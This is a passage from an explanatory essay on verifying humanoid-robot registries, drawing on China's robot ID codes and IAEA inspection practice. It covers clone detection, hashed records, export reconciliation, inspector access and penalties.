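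Clones are easiest to detect when the same identity appears in two distant places at nearly the same time. If reports under one robot's identity come from Shenzhen at nine o'clock and Beijing at ten, at least one is false. A robot with only a copied label can also be detected by asking it to prove that it holds the matching key.

If a thief has extracted the key, the original robot and its clone can both sign reports. The authority could detect this by requiring each robot to number its reports in sequence. If the original and the clone both send a report numbered 501, the authority knows that two machines are using the same key, but not which is genuine. It would have to suspend both until someone inspected them. A clone that never reports would escape this check, but it would also receive no lease.

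Wear records could also help reveal two robots sharing one code. The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code* reports that the Chinese platform logs joint wear, battery status and AI training data. If the records for one code alternated between a knee with 3,000 hours of wear and a knee with 200, either someone had replaced the knee or two robots were using the code. The parts balance is a good backstop because a second robot with a copied code still needs its own actuators.

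### Rival makers and foreign fleets

A complete registry would show how many robots each company makes, who buys them and which suppliers it uses. Competitors would pay for that information, so companies have a reason to withhold it. Each maker could instead keep its detailed records and send the authority a hash of them every day. If the maker later changed those records, they would no longer match the hash. When inspectors select 50 robots, the maker reveals only those 50 entries and the data needed to check them against the hash. This protects trade secrets, but it doesn't stop a company from leaving a robot out of its records. Inspectors would still need the suppliers' totals to catch that.

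Companies outside the scheme are a simpler problem. More than 100 companies had joined China's platform by May, while Xinhua counts over 500 key enterprises in the sector. Some of the 500 probably make parts rather than whole robots, so the figures don't show that four-fifths of robot makers are missing. Rivals can also help find missing companies, because a company that pays for codes and audits has a good reason to report one that doesn't.

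Even when everyone is honest, an exported robot may leave one country's list and never join another's. For nuclear material, the shipper and the receiver both report each transfer, and the IAEA compares the reports. Robot registries could use a similar check by keeping each exported robot on the exporting country's list until the importing country confirms its arrival. If a company exports 500 robots and the importing country confirms 470, the other 30 still need to be accounted for.

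China's two-character country code already shows where a robot came from, but agreeing to share data would probably be harder than agreeing on a common format. An American hospital or a Chinese factory is unlikely to want the other country's government to know where its robots are. Each country could keep its own list and share only the serial numbers of robots that cross the border. A country with no registry could still receive robots and lose track of them, unless exporters refused to sell there.

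### Who could inspect

No international body inspects humanoid robots, so a government that wanted an outside inspector would have to adapt an existing organization. Product-testing laboratories know how to examine machines, but robot makers usually choose and pay them. Insurers have money at stake and would want accurate records, but they would see only insured robots and miss hidden fleets, whose owners won't buy policies. A product-safety authority has legal powers that laboratories and insurers lack. It could hire laboratories to do the technical work, as long as it paid them itself and rotated them between companies.

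China's industry ministry already runs the scheme through its committee, but it is also responsible for promoting the industry, so a separate market regulator would be a better auditor. If two governments suspect each other of hiding fleets, neither would trust the other's regulator, and they would need joint inspections or a new international agency.

Whoever does the work would need several kinds of access:

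- the full history of the registry, including cancelled codes and scrapped robots
- shipment records directly from the makers of controlled parts
- entry to factories, stores and repair shops at short notice
- a free choice of which robots to examine, and its own equipment for challenging their keys
- permission to follow evidence to a site that nobody has declared

Short notice of inspections matters because robots can walk out of a building. Under the Additional Protocol, IAEA inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but two hours can be enough when they are already on a site and want to see another building there. In 24 hours, a company could load 35 robots onto a truck and clean up the space they had occupied. It would have more trouble removing charging stations and test benches or hiding a year of electricity bills.

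The protocol also lets a country cover sensitive equipment during a visit, as long as inspectors can still check what they came to check. A robot maker could similarly cover an unreleased robot hand while inspectors count the boxes around it. Private homes need stronger protection. A balance that is off by one robot would not justify searching the homes on a street, and inspectors should need a court's permission to enter a home.

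Inspectors also need a way to penalize a company that refuses entry or can't explain a gap in its accounts. Fines might not deter an owner who expects a hidden fleet to be worth more than the fine. Withholding the next build quota would put more pressure on a manufacturer, because production would stop until the accounts balanced. It would have much less effect on an owner who already had enough robots and parts to carry on without a new quota.
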